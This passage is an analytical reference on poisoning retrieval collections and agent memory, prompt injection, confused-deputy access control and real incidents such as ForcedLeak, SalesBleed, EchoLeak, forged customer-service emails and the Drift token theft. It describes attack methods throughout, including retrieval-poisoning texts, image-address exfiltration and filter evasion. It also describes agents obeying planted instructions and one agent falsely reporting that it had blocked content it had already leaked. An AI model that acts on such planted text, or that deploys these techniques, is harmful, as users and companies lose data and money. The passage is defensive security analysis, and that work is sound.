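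In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) showed how to exploit this. Their attacker picks a question and a false answer, for example that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. The planted text must be close enough to the question for the software to retrieve it, and it must also lead the model to the false answer. These requirements can conflict, since a text that only repeats the question is easy to retrieve but contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore joined two passages, one written to resemble the question and the other to support the false answer.

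Researchers planted five malicious texts for each chosen question in a collection of 2,681,468 genuine ones. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of these questions, although the attacker could not see the collection or query the model or the retrieval software. Five other attacks each succeeded on less than 70% of the questions.

The size of the collection offered little protection because the model reads only the few passages the software fetches. If the software fetches five, five good fakes can fill every place. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) needed only one planted text per question and reported better results than existing attacks. This is a harder test because a single fake usually appears alongside accurate passages in the same context.

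The 97% figure comes from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, and newer models may detect more contradictions. They will do best on well-known facts, such as who runs OpenAI. No model learns a particular shop's latest returns policy from its training, so it has to rely on what it retrieves for questions like that.

The attacker also has to guess what people will ask, because a text planted for one question usually has no effect on others. This is a small obstacle when the system serves a shop, since questions such as whether a kettle is noisy are easy to guess.

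### An agent's memory

Retrieved text normally stays in the collection where someone put it, but an agent with memory can copy an outsider's sentence into its own notes. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, published a systematic study of this in June 2026. They describe four ways for text to get into memory:

1. The text tells the agent to remember something, and it does.
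2. The developer's instructions tell the agent to save anything relevant, and the model judges the text to be relevant.
3. The conversation grows too long, and the text ends up in the summary that replaces it.
4. The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, including a step that the attacker added.

The attacker in their study cannot open the agent's memory or write to the agent as its user, so the planted text arrives in a document, email, web page or tool result. They tested 3,240 cases on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. After each task they checked whether the planted content was in memory. If it was, they started a new session with a related question and checked whether the content influenced the response.

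| Planted text | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: influenced a later session, if stored | HERMES: stored | HERMES: influenced a later session, if stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open command to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command that waits for the user to say something like "yes" | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Claim repeated until it enters a summary | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
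| Plausible false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| Invented record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Extra step in a reusable procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

The whole attack worked in about 5% of cases on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES, based on multiplying the two rates for each kind of text and averaging the results. Both agents ran the same model, so the difference came from the software around it. HERMES saves notes more readily and loads its memory into the context at the start of every session. OpenClaw checks its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

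The results might differ with other models. For email, web and chat tasks, Dash and colleagues also pasted the planted text into the context and labeled it as untrusted, whereas a deployed agent would have fetched it with a tool.

How long such a note stays effective depends on how the memory works. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one text in a tool result during an agent's first session and followed it through later tasks, using five memory systems and the model GPT-5.6 Luna. Four of the systems stored at least part of the text more than 97% of the time. One of the four, Graphiti, brought the text back in only a third of later tasks, while A-MEM did so in 90%.

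With the planted text in its original wording, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. After another model rewrote the text to suit each system, the range was 9% to 46%. In longer sequences of up to 60 sessions, the effect faded in four systems but held steady at around 15% of tasks in Letta, which keeps some of its notes in every context.

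These agents started with empty memories, which favours the attacker. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memories with about 50 harmless conversations, the planted text influenced at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none in Letta. A low rate per task can still add up over a sequence of tasks. In Memora, which had the 5.3% rate, the attack succeeded at least once in 45% of the sequences.

The planted text also spread in all five systems. When an agent acted on it, the software could save a record of that action as a new memory. Deleting the original note would then leave a copy behind.

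Older results can overstate the risk. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) discusses an attack that uses only ordinary queries. The attack's inventors claimed that it got into memory over 95% of the time and succeeded over 70% of the time on most datasets, but largely in idealised settings. According to *MemPoison* (2026), earlier attacks fail against memories that store information selectively, and its own attack aims to get past that selection. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that many studies give the attacker direct access to the memory or the user's login. An attacker with that much access has already broken in. Planting text through a web page or an email requires no such access, and researchers have shown such attacks on commercial products, including Google's Gemini.

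### Planted falsehoods and planted instructions

Text in a retrieval collection or a memory can cause harm through false information or through instructions to the model. Suppose an attacker steals a web editor's password and changes the phone number on a retailer's warranty page. When a customer asks how to claim for a faulty toaster, the assistant retrieves the page and gives her the number, as its developers intended. She calls it and reads her card details to the attacker.

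The warranty page contains a planted false number but no instruction to the model. A model that ignored every command in retrieved text would still pass on the number, as would an employee who looked it up on the same page.

The recall note in the kettle review is a planted instruction, a prompt injection stored for later. If the model used the review only as information about kettles, Tom's transcript would not go to the attacker. Defences against injection therefore apply to the note, but they do not help with the phone number, which someone has to check against a reliable record.

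The boundary between a factual statement and an instruction is less clear when an agent acts on what it treats as true. In an example from Dash and colleagues, a document about a company's wifi describes re-entering a password at a certain website as standard procedure. This is phrased as a fact, but an agent that treats it as true may hand over the password. Similarly, if the attacker had changed the retailer's returns page to say that customers may claim a full refund without returning the goods, the assistant would have started paying such claims.

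Models seem better at spotting planted commands than planted facts. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested a banking assistant whose user had named the account to pay. A planted notice listed a different account as plain data. When the conversation grew long, a model summarised it, and other software used the summary to decide which payments to allow.

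When the user then asked to pay the rent, the software would have allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases. With a different model setting the permissions, the figure was 59%. When the software worked from the user's own words instead of the summary, it never allowed the payment. Leading models usually flagged planted instructions in their summaries but rarely flagged planted data.

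Fei and colleagues also prove a limit, similar to the one Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found for unverifiable claims. Software that receives only text, with no reliable sign of who wrote it, can refuse forged records more often than genuine ones only to the extent that their text differs. If the attacker copies the genuine format perfectly, the software must accept both equally often. A more capable model would face the same limit, but a record of who wrote each entry could remove it.

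### Permission to write

Amira's attacker had to steal permission to edit the warranty page, but the person who wrote the kettle review got permission to post it by registering as a customer. Outsiders can add to stored data in this way wherever a business invites them to contribute, and a company that carefully checks who can read its data may never have listed who can add to it.

OWASP lists several ways to poison data. An attacker can break into an organisation's data store, intercept data on its way there, or tamper with it at a supplier. An attacker can also enter false data without breaking in, through normal use of the service, for example by opening fake accounts and posting favourable reviews so that a system recommends a product more often. OWASP adds that retrieval collections need the same protection as training data, because both control what the model does.

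Access to the training data may matter more than the number of documents, even in pre-training. Anthropic argues that its 250-document result is of limited use to attackers, because their main difficulty is getting specific text into the training data. Someone who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer.

The fictional retailer could tighten access to its help pages without inconveniencing any customer, but to keep reviews, it has to let outsiders write them.

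## Why do both attacks become questions of identity and permission?

The retailer can't stop strangers writing reviews, and no model reliably ignores what strangers write. But the retailer does control what its assistant has permission to do. Many security researchers therefore treat prompt injection and data poisoning as problems of identity and access. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

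1. Outsiders can influence what a model outputs, through text it reads or data it learned from.
2. Other software acts on that output with the authority of some principal, such as a customer or a service account.
3. So the damage those actions do cannot exceed what that principal has permission to do.

The argument doesn't depend on how often attacks succeed. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) turn it into a test for agents. They assume that an attacker controls everything the model outputs, and ask whether the agent is still limited to what somebody explicitly delegated to it. Similarly, *PRISM* (2026) describes a way to trim the set of tools an agent can use. This does not prevent injection, but it reduces the privileges an attacker can reach afterwards.

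The conclusion is close to a truism, since a program cannot do what the systems around it block. The conclusion's usefulness depends on how much authority the principal has and how much of the possible harm requires permission.

### A compiler with two sources of authority

The problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers shared a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so engineers had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and named it as the file for the debugging notes. The operating system checked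 only whether the compiler was allowed to write there, so the compiler destroyed the billing records.

Hardy pointed out that the code for writing debugging notes had been correct until engineers gave the compiler its licence. The compiler then had authority from both the customer and the licence, but no way to specify which to use for a particular file. Tymshare added a command for switching between them, but some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority.

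Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. Customers would give the compiler a capability instead of a file name. A customer without permission to write to the billing file would have no capability for it.

The retailer's order lookup has the same flaw as the compiler. If Colin types Priya's order number, the database checks the orders account's permission instead of Colin's.

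Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, express the condition formally. They write *R* for the set of permissions, so that (*a*, *b*) is in *R* if *a* may access *b*. An agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for an authenticated user and both of these hold:

- (user, resource) ∉ *R*
- (agent, resource) ∈ *R*

Colin is signed in but has no permission to open Priya's order, and he gets it through an account that has permission. He doesn't need an injection or even a lie to do this. He could just ask the model for the order, and the model could fetch it if it detected nothing wrong with the request.

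The theft of Tom's order through the kettle review does not meet this condition, because Tom may see his own order. Siu and colleagues classify the theft as indirect prompt injection, which they define as an action that follows an instruction from an unauthenticated source and does not serve the user's task. Surapani and colleagues use "confused deputy" more broadly, to include untrusted text that borrows a user's authority. In their sense, the assistant is the deputy of the reviewer, who has no access to Tom's order. The difference matters because software that compares the signed-in customer with the order's owner will stop Colin but not the reviewer.

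Ordinary software can make that comparison, since databases have long kept records of who may open what. Recognising an indirect injection by the definition above is much harder, because it requires knowing which passage in the context caused an action. Siu and colleagues call this an open problem in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. The access argument is appealing partly because it replaces a question about the model with one that software can settle by checking a database.

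### The principal hierarchy

Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals in an agent system in five layers:

| Layer | Principal | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human user | Priya, Tom or Colin |
| 1 | Operator | The retailer, which sets the returns policy and creates the service accounts |
| 2 | Main agent | The website assistant |
| 3 | Sub-agents, to which the main agent gives parts of a task | None |
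| 4 | Tool endpoints | The orders database, the review search and the mail system |

Authority comes from the user, within limits the operator sets, and should narrow each time one principal passes it to another. Text, such as a gift message in an order, travels in the opposite direction, from the tools to the model. Surapani and colleagues therefore keep separate records of who gave authority to whom and of where each piece of content came from. They describe indirect injection as content from layer 4 borrowing the authority of layer 0. The risk is greater at the retailer because the service accounts belong to the operator, so a planted review can lead the model to act with the retailer's authority over every order, which no customer has.

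In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user gave it permission only to read. The sub-agent has a valid payment credential, so it pays. The payment service correctly authenticates the sub-agent but cannot tell that an email prompted the payment. Every program in the chain has a genuine identity, but the user has not authorised any of them to make payments.

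Surapani and colleagues conclude that the severity of an injection depends on the authority available when it succeeds, not on how sophisticated the prompt is. They also note that, unlike Hardy's compiler, an agent makes probabilistic decisions that depend on its context, gets its authority through several parties, and receives the hostile request inside a document or email. Tymshare could change its compiler to keep the two sources of authority apart, but nobody has a reliable way to do this inside a model, which is why David C called the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

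He also passed on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. If the retailer followed this rule, the assistant would lose access to Tom's order as soon as it read a stranger's review. The recall note would fail, but Tom would also have to start a new conversation to ask where his parcel was.

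### Why the cause of a tool call matters little

A model under prompt injection and a model with a backdoor can produce the same tool call. Mellafe Zuvic's example is a call that changes the account where a business receives its money. The cause might be an instruction hidden in an email or a trigger phrase that activates a backdoor. Either way, the surrounding software receives a function name and the attacker's account number. If it checks that number against the business's approved accounts, it rejects the call regardless of the cause. This is useful because detecting a backdoor in a model's parameters is still an unsolved research problem.

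The same reasoning covers a model's own mistakes. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) ran two small open models as agents on 13 tasks. With no attacker and no checks, the smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, did something unauthorised in 40% of episodes. The strictest of four sets of checks, which limited each call to what the user's task required, reduced this to zero. The model also completed more tasks, 71% instead of 50%, because the checks stopped it from spoiling its own work. The larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, made no such mistakes even without checks.

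The equivalence holds only for tool calls. As Mellafe Zuvic acknowledges, a check on tool calls does not detect poisoning, restore a clean model or constrain text that the model returns to a user. A malicious model file can also contain code that runs when an engineer loads it, before the model has generated anything. That code need not make a tool call, so the organisation has to scan files or use safer formats.

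The two attacks also need different repairs. After blocking a tool call caused by the kettle review, the retailer can delete the review. But blocking a call caused by a backdoor leaves the backdoor in the model, which may respond to the next trigger without using a tool.

### One record or 400,000

The retailer can calculate how much difference permissions make. Suppose each of its 400,000 customers has one order record, and an attacker gains full control of the model's output during one conversation. The number of records within reach is the number that the identity behind the order lookup may open:

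| Identity behind the order lookup | Records within reach |
|---|---|
| The orders account | 400,000 |
| The signed-in customer | 1 |

If the model has only the customer's own permissions, the database gives it only her orders, whatever it requests. The same change to the refund tool reduces the most one conversation could pay out from £20 million to £50.

These are upper limits, and an actual attack might not reach them. The order lookup returns one order at a time, so copying every order would take 400,000 calls, and the retailer might notice long before the end.

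Permissions also change how much damage a rare failure can do. Suppose the kettle review contains an instruction to look up other people's orders. At OpenAI's measured failure rate of 0.21%, about four of 2,000 attempts would succeed. If the assistant uses each customer's own permission, the attacker can reach about four records. If it uses the orders account, the attacker can reach every record after one success, and the chance of at least one success is 98.5% if the attempts are independent.

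A model that resisted ten times as well would lower the expected number of successes to 0.42. The attacker would then get less than half a record on average if the lookup used customers' own permissions, but would still have a 34% chance of reaching all 400,000 if it used the orders account. For this retailer, changing the identity behind the lookup reduces the expected loss of records far more than a tenfold improvement in the model.

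Dantuluri and Sundi found a similar contrast when they simulated 2,000 random scenarios in which an attacker had taken over a sub-agent. When the sub-agent inherited a broad credential, it could always reach all 8,100 possible actions. When a separate program issued it a credential for its own task only, it could reach an average of 1.5.

Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles, and their tests used no live model. The result also follows almost directly from the design, because a credential for one or two actions permits only those actions. Their more useful observation is that every system a company connects adds to what a broad credential can reach, while the reach of a task-specific credential stays the same.

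### Harm that stays within permission

Suppose the retailer now makes every order lookup and refund with the signed-in customer's own permission but changes nothing else. Some attacks still work:

| Attack | Whose permission it exceeds | Effect of using the customer's permission |
|---|---|---|
| Colin asks for Priya's order | Colin's | Blocks the attack |
| The kettle review sends Tom's order to a stranger | The reviewer's, but not Tom's | Limits each successful attack to one customer's record |
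| An attacker puts a false phone number on the warranty page | That of the editor whose password the attacker stole, only if the editor had no right to change that page | None |
| Colin falsely reports that his own kettle is broken | Nobody's | Limits the loss to 50 pounds |

In Tom's case, the database is right to release the order, because the request comes from Tom's session and the order is his. The harm occurs when the assistant emails the transcript to a stranger. Restricting transcripts to the address on Tom's account would prevent this. This restriction is still access control, but it governs where information may go as well as who may read it. Siu and colleagues treat this as a separate requirement, called data isolation, and found few defences that address it.

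Even with that restriction, the recall note could make the assistant ask Tom to enter his details on the attacker's website. The assistant would then have sent information only to Tom, who would hand over the details himself.

The false phone number is harder to explain as an access problem. Every customer may read the warranty page, so the assistant doesn't exceed its permissions when it repeats the number. If the assistant uses each customer's own permissions, it can reach one order record instead of 400,000, but all 400,000 customers could still receive the false number. Tighter control over who can edit the page would help, but it wouldn't correct an honest editor's mistake or stop a poisoned model from inventing a number.

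Colin's lie about the kettle misuses the assistant within its permissions. He is signed in, the order is his, and refunds are part of the assistant's job. Dantuluri and Sundi describe this kind of misuse: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Their task-specific credentials would stop the assistant from refunding somebody else's order, but not from refunding Colin's own order on a false claim. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the same limit for narrow credentials in general, which do not stop harmful actions within the allowed scope.

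The retailer can tolerate this because 50 pounds is a small sum. An agent that pays a manufacturer's suppliers needs authority over much larger amounts, and an attacker with a forged invoice could misuse all of it. Least privilege can't remove that authority, because it removes only the permissions that a job doesn't need.

Some jobs also require an agent to read from many sources. Surapani and colleagues warn that an agent with access to a company's records, support tickets, messages and code changes may infer a commercial secret that no single source contains. The agent has permission for each lookup, so checking the lookups one at a time would not reveal the problem.

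Aljumaily and colleagues measured how much harm attackers can do through actions an agent is permitted to take. They hid instructions in what two models read and ran 156 attack episodes with each. Under the strictest checks, the models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of episodes, but the attacker reached the goal in only 1.3% and 7.7%. Those successes all came from one task, in which the agent had permission to write a report on pressure readings and the attack made it write a false one. All 12 attacks on that task succeeded against the larger model, which accounts for its 7.7%. The scoring counted a false report only if it contained the attacker's exact phrase, so the true rates may be higher.

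They also simulated a model that always obeyed the attacker and tried every attack available. The strictest checks stopped every action the researchers rated as severe. In 23.1% of episodes, the attacker still achieved something, such as a false report or a permitted email with a phishing link in it. Average harm was 0.69 out of 10, compared with 10 with no defence. The researchers conclude that stricter checks on the values in a call cannot reduce the remaining harm.

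The harm score is low partly because the scale Aljumaily and colleagues built rates each tool, not what the agent does with it, so any false report scores 3. A report that wrongly describes the pressure in a chemical plant as normal could do more damage than many of the actions the checks blocked. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that some operators would give false content a higher harm score.

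Permissions also leave gaps for a theoretical reason. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk used a small formal programming language to show that checking only the deputy's own permissions offers no defence against confused deputy attacks. Capabilities stop attacks like the one at Tymshare, in which the attacker tells the deputy which file to use, but they do not stop every attack in which outside data influences how the deputy uses permissions it already holds. Capabilities alone were enough only under restrictions that made the language useless for almost all practical purposes. With fewer restrictions, the researchers had to track where each value came from.

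The proof concerns conventional programs, but a language model closely fits the difficult case because any text in its context may influence which tool it calls. Permissions can limit what the assistant does for Tom, but they don't record whether he or a reviewer prompted an action.

The access argument also depends on outsiders being unable to change permissions. Siu and colleagues describe a document that plants a false note in an agent's memory that a user called Alice temporarily has administrator rights over every database. If the agent's memory determines what Alice may see, the attacker has expanded her access without changing the real permission records. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no part of an access policy come from a model's output, even indirectly.

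If permissions are narrow and outsiders can't change them, access control can firmly limit which records an attacker reaches, which systems they change and how much money they move. It can't limit as firmly what people do after reading something false, and it doesn't block misuse that looks the same as the agent's proper work.

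## What has happened to AI systems that outsiders could reach?

Attacks much like the recall note in the kettle review have worked on real products. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers planted text in web forms and emails, and assistants sold by Salesforce and Microsoft sent private data out in response. Another researcher posed as other people and got customer-service chatbots to act on those people's accounts. In the most damaging case, criminals stole a sales chatbot's access tokens and used them to copy data from many companies at once, without having to trick the chatbot.

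### Two leaks through one web form

Salesforce sells software that companies use to keep records of their customers and sales. Its Agentforce product lets employees ask an AI agent about those records. Companies can also use Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature, which saves whatever a visitor types into a public web form as a "lead", the record of a possible customer. Anyone who fills in the form can therefore write to the company's database without an account.

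In July 2025 the security company Noma Security told Salesforce about ForcedLeak, its name for an attack through this form. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the flaw affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on. The attacker submitted a lead containing instructions, which took effect only when an employee asked the agent about that lead. The agent had permission to read leads so that it could answer questions about them. According to Willison's *ForcedLeak*, the instructions mixed trivial questions, such as what colour red and yellow make, with a request for the leads' email addresses. The next instruction was to end the reply with an image whose web address contained those email addresses.

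The data left through the image's address. To display an image, a browser requests it from the server named in the address, so whoever runs that server receives everything in the address. Zenity, another security company, traces the technique to June 2023, when Johann Rehberger demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

ForcedLeak was a demonstration by researchers, with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Salesforce allowed images only from approved domains, but one of those domains had expired. The researchers bought it for five dollars, according to a story carried by updategamers (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reported that Salesforce then secured the domain again and enforced a list of permitted addresses called Trusted URLs.

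A year later Zenity got around Trusted URLs. It published the attack as SalesBleed on 24 September 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*). The attack began with the same form, and an employee's ordinary request to process a new lead triggered it. The agent then queried other records and sent out company names and deal sizes.

Reports differ on whose permissions the agent used. Antipov (2026, *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*) writes that it could reach records that the employee who asked was allowed to access. 三村 (2026, *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*) describes the permissions as the agent's own and adds that in Zenity's test setup they covered customer accounts as well as leads. Under either description, strangers could reach records about existing customers through a sales enquiry form.

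Antipov describes two ways the data left without anyone clicking a link. The first again used an image address, which got past the Trusted URLs filter because the filter mishandled some domain endings and special characters. After the browser had sent the data, the agent could even tell the employee that security policies had blocked the content. The second used Slack, a workplace messaging service that fetches links to show previews. Zenity also found that the agent could reply in Slack discussions without asking anyone to confirm and without clearly showing who had started the action. An outsider could therefore send phishing messages to a company's staff in the name of the company's assistant.

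The planted lead stayed in the database, so its instructions could take effect each time someone asked about it. Zenity reported the problems on 1 June 2026. Salesforce fixed the address filter on 18 August, and Zenity confirmed on 20 August that Slack messages now showed who was behind them. By 21 September, risky Slack actions required the user's confirmation by default. SalesBleed was also a demonstration, and 三村 found no real-world abuse in the public documents.

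Salesforce's repairs dealt mostly with the routes by which data could leave. 三村 points out that Trusted URLs is one layer of defence and does not prevent prompt injection. According to Salesforce's *Security Advisories*, the company began requiring human confirmation in August 2025 for actions such as cancelling orders and resetting passwords, and said it was applying the measure to all standard Agentforce actions. The Slack reply came from a standard set of actions, yet still ran without confirmation in 2026.

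### An email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chat history. Only people inside the organisation can use it, but anyone can send them an email. Aim Labs, a security research group, needed only to email an employee for the attack it called EchoLeak, which Ravia (2025) describes in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

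The attacker's email first had to get past a Microsoft filter for prompt injections, so Aim Labs worded the instructions as though they were meant for the employee and never mentioned AI. Copilot also had to retrieve the email when the employee asked about something else. Aim Labs therefore made the email very long, divided it into sections on subjects that staff commonly ask about, such as leave and onboarding, and repeated the instructions in each section. When an employee asked about leave, Copilot would load the attacker's email into its context along with genuine company documents.

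Copilot searched with the employee's access, so the attack could expose only what that employee could reach. But an employee's mailbox, shared files and chats can hold a lot of information, and the planted text included an instruction to pick out the most sensitive information in the model's context.

Copilot removed links and images that pointed outside the organisation, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The browser also would load images only from domains that Microsoft had approved, but one of these belonged to Microsoft Teams and offered a service that would fetch any other address on request. Aim Labs used this service as a relay, so Microsoft's server delivered the stolen text.

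Aim Labs contacted Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. Reddy and Gujral (2025) conclude in *EchoLeak* that private disclosure prevented harm.

Copilot was running on GPT-4 at the time, and current flagship models resist planted instructions far better. A more resistant model would have made the email less likely to work. But the weaknesses in the link filter and the Teams relay had little to do with the model, and an attacker who found another wording could still have exploited them.

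### Chatbots that believed the sender

In the Salesforce and Microsoft attacks, the assistant had information identifying the employee it was working for. Inti De Ceukelaire attacked customer-service agents that could not reliably identify their users. He is a founding member of Intigriti, a company that runs bug bounties, in which organisations pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) reports that the research earned more than $50,000 in a few weekends.

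One chatbot emailed customers a transcript and let them continue the conversation by replying. It relied on the sender address displayed on incoming email, which is easy to forge. De Ceukelaire emailed the chatbot under a victim's address and used a simple prompt to make it send the victim a phishing email from the company's real support address. The fictional retailer's transcript tool carries a similar risk.

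Some chatbots could also open or change customer accounts. With a forged email, De Ceukelaire could then use the victim's permissions, and he received the reply if he had copied himself on the message. Checks on incoming email did not always prevent this, because an email can name more than one sender. In one version of the attack, the mail system verified the attacker's address while the agent looked up the victim's account.

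An email that really came from the victim's mailbox could still carry an attacker's request. In another version, the attacker emails the victim, posing as the support department, and puts an instruction in the subject line. If the victim is on holiday, an automatic out-of-office reply sends that subject line to the real support address. The agent then receives an authentic email from the customer that asks for, say, a transfer of money.

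Attackers could forge a conversation's history as easily as its sender. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire show an email in which the attacker typed a fake quotation of an earlier approval from the support team. The company's software displayed the quotation as a real message from staff, and the agent went ahead with a refund of $4,200. Forged quotations were also the most common successful trick in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments, and this case shows that they can also work outside the laboratory.

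Researchers did all of this work for bounties, which are some evidence that companies took the problems seriously. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire name almost none of the companies and seldom describe a fix, though they mention that Google declined to fix a related flaw in Chrome's AI assistant. The findings don't include a count of the chatbots that resisted attack, so they can't be used to estimate how common such flaws are.

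In December 2025, the security firm Pen Test Partners published flaws in the customer-facing chatbot of the railway operator Eurostar, including prompt injection and conversation identifiers that the system did not verify. According to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*, the company accused the researchers of blackmail. Such reactions may discourage others from reporting flaws.

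### The Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, a company that makes sales software. Customers connect Drift to other systems, including Salesforce, using access tokens. In August 2025 an attacker obtained tokens for many of these connections.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated the theft for Google in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. From 8 August to at least 18 August, the attacker presented the stolen tokens to Salesforce and used the permissions that customers had given Drift, without having to write anything that a model would read. The attacker ran ordinary database queries to export large volumes of customer accounts, user details and support cases, then searched the copies for passwords and for keys to other services. The attacker also deleted the query jobs, but the logs survived.

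On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens. Google then learned that the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised all Drift customers to treat any token connected to the product as compromised. Salesforce cut off Drift on 27 August and all other Salesloft software a day later. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the theft might have affected, according to The Hacker News (2025).

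The Drift theft was a criminal attack on live customer data, and similar attacks followed. Microsoft (2026) describes a series of campaigns up to mid-2026 in which attackers abused trusted connections to services such as Salesforce, sometimes after deceiving staff by phone. The Drift theft involved an AI product, but any program with the same tokens would have exposed the same records.

The cases offer a rough test of the argument that access matters more than the model:

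| Case | Would a model that ignored planted instructions have prevented it? | Would limiting the system to the user's own permissions have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak and SalesBleed | Yes | No, though it would cap the loss at what the employee could open |
| EchoLeak | Yes | No, because Copilot already worked within the employee's access |
| Forged customer emails | Mostly not, because the request seemed to come from the customer | No, because the system had identified the wrong customer |
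| Drift tokens | No, because no model took part | No, because the attacker used the connection's permissions directly |

Limiting a system to its user's permissions would not have fully prevented any of these incidents, so that change alone is not a complete defence. Accurate permissions are also of little use if the system assigns them to the wrong person, as the forged emails and stolen tokens show.

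### Poisoning outside the laboratory

The planted Salesforce lead counts as data poisoning as well as prompt injection, because it was stored in a database until an agent read it. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire found a purer example of poisoning in a chatbot that drew its answers from the company's own website. They posted a comment in the site's forum about a nonexistent promotional code. Once the indexing software had copied the page, the chatbot could cite the comment to customers who asked about discounts, and staff saw a reference that looked like any other internal document. In a second example, a user chose an account name that put their profile page at an address the software always reads, then planted instructions on the page.

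Those were demonstrations, but businesses have tried to poison assistants' memories for commercial gain. Microsoft (2026) examined websites with buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens an assistant such as ChatGPT or Copilot with a message already filled in. The message contains a request to summarize the page, followed by an instruction to remember the company behind the site as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

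Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind in links that passed through email. The prompts came from 31 companies in fields including health, finance and law. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software produces the buttons, and its promoters advertise it as a way for websites to "build presence in AI memory".

In this attack, the outsider writes in the user's message box. The model receives the text with the user's role and authority, so ranking users above web pages gives no protection. The attack uses the user's permission to change their assistant's memory. If the assistant saves the text, the text slants its advice weeks later, and the attack doesn't need to extract any data. Microsoft says it has added protections to Copilot and could no longer reproduce some of the reported behaviour. Users can also check their saved memories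 and delete any they don't recognise.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the note, or whether any recommendation changed. It observed that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, planted notes had much less influence on agents whose memories already held ordinary conversations, which suggests some caution about the effect. The practice matters mainly because it takes little effort and because companies with reputations to lose were willing to try it.

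Propaganda sites written for models to absorb would work on a similar principle, with a political aim and a much larger audience. They are harder to document because when a chatbot repeats a false claim from such a site, an outsider usually can't tell whether the model learned it in training or retrieved it while answering. The claim may also have spread to other sites, and the publisher may have been writing for human readers. Graf and colleagues' work on planted comments did not study a real campaign.

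Backdoors are the least documented attack. They are so hard to notice that the absence of well-documented cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried to plant one.

### How common are these attacks?

OWASP ranks the ten main security risks for applications built on language models. In its August 2026 edition, prompt injection came first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, supply chain risks, and data and model poisoning. Excessive agency means giving a system more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. SC Media explains that the poisoning of retrieval results falls under the ninth entry, which covers weaknesses in embeddings and the databases that store them. The list therefore splits what this reference calls data poisoning between two entries, and neither rank reflects all of it.

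Earlier editions of OWASP's LLM Top 10 relied on practitioners' judgement. For the new edition, OWASP also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, according to ReversingLabs. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for automated classifiers to sort them by type. OWASP then gave the practitioners' vote about 75% of the weight and the incident data about 25%, according to Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*.

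The two differed sharply on injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

That may well be true, but the incident data can't confirm it. A low count could mean that defences stop most attacks, that few people attempt them, or that victims don't notice. OWASP would need to know how many systems were exposed and how many attempts they faced to tell these explanations apart. Practitioners may also vote for the risk they hear about most, and the companies that publicise injection flaws often sell protection against them.

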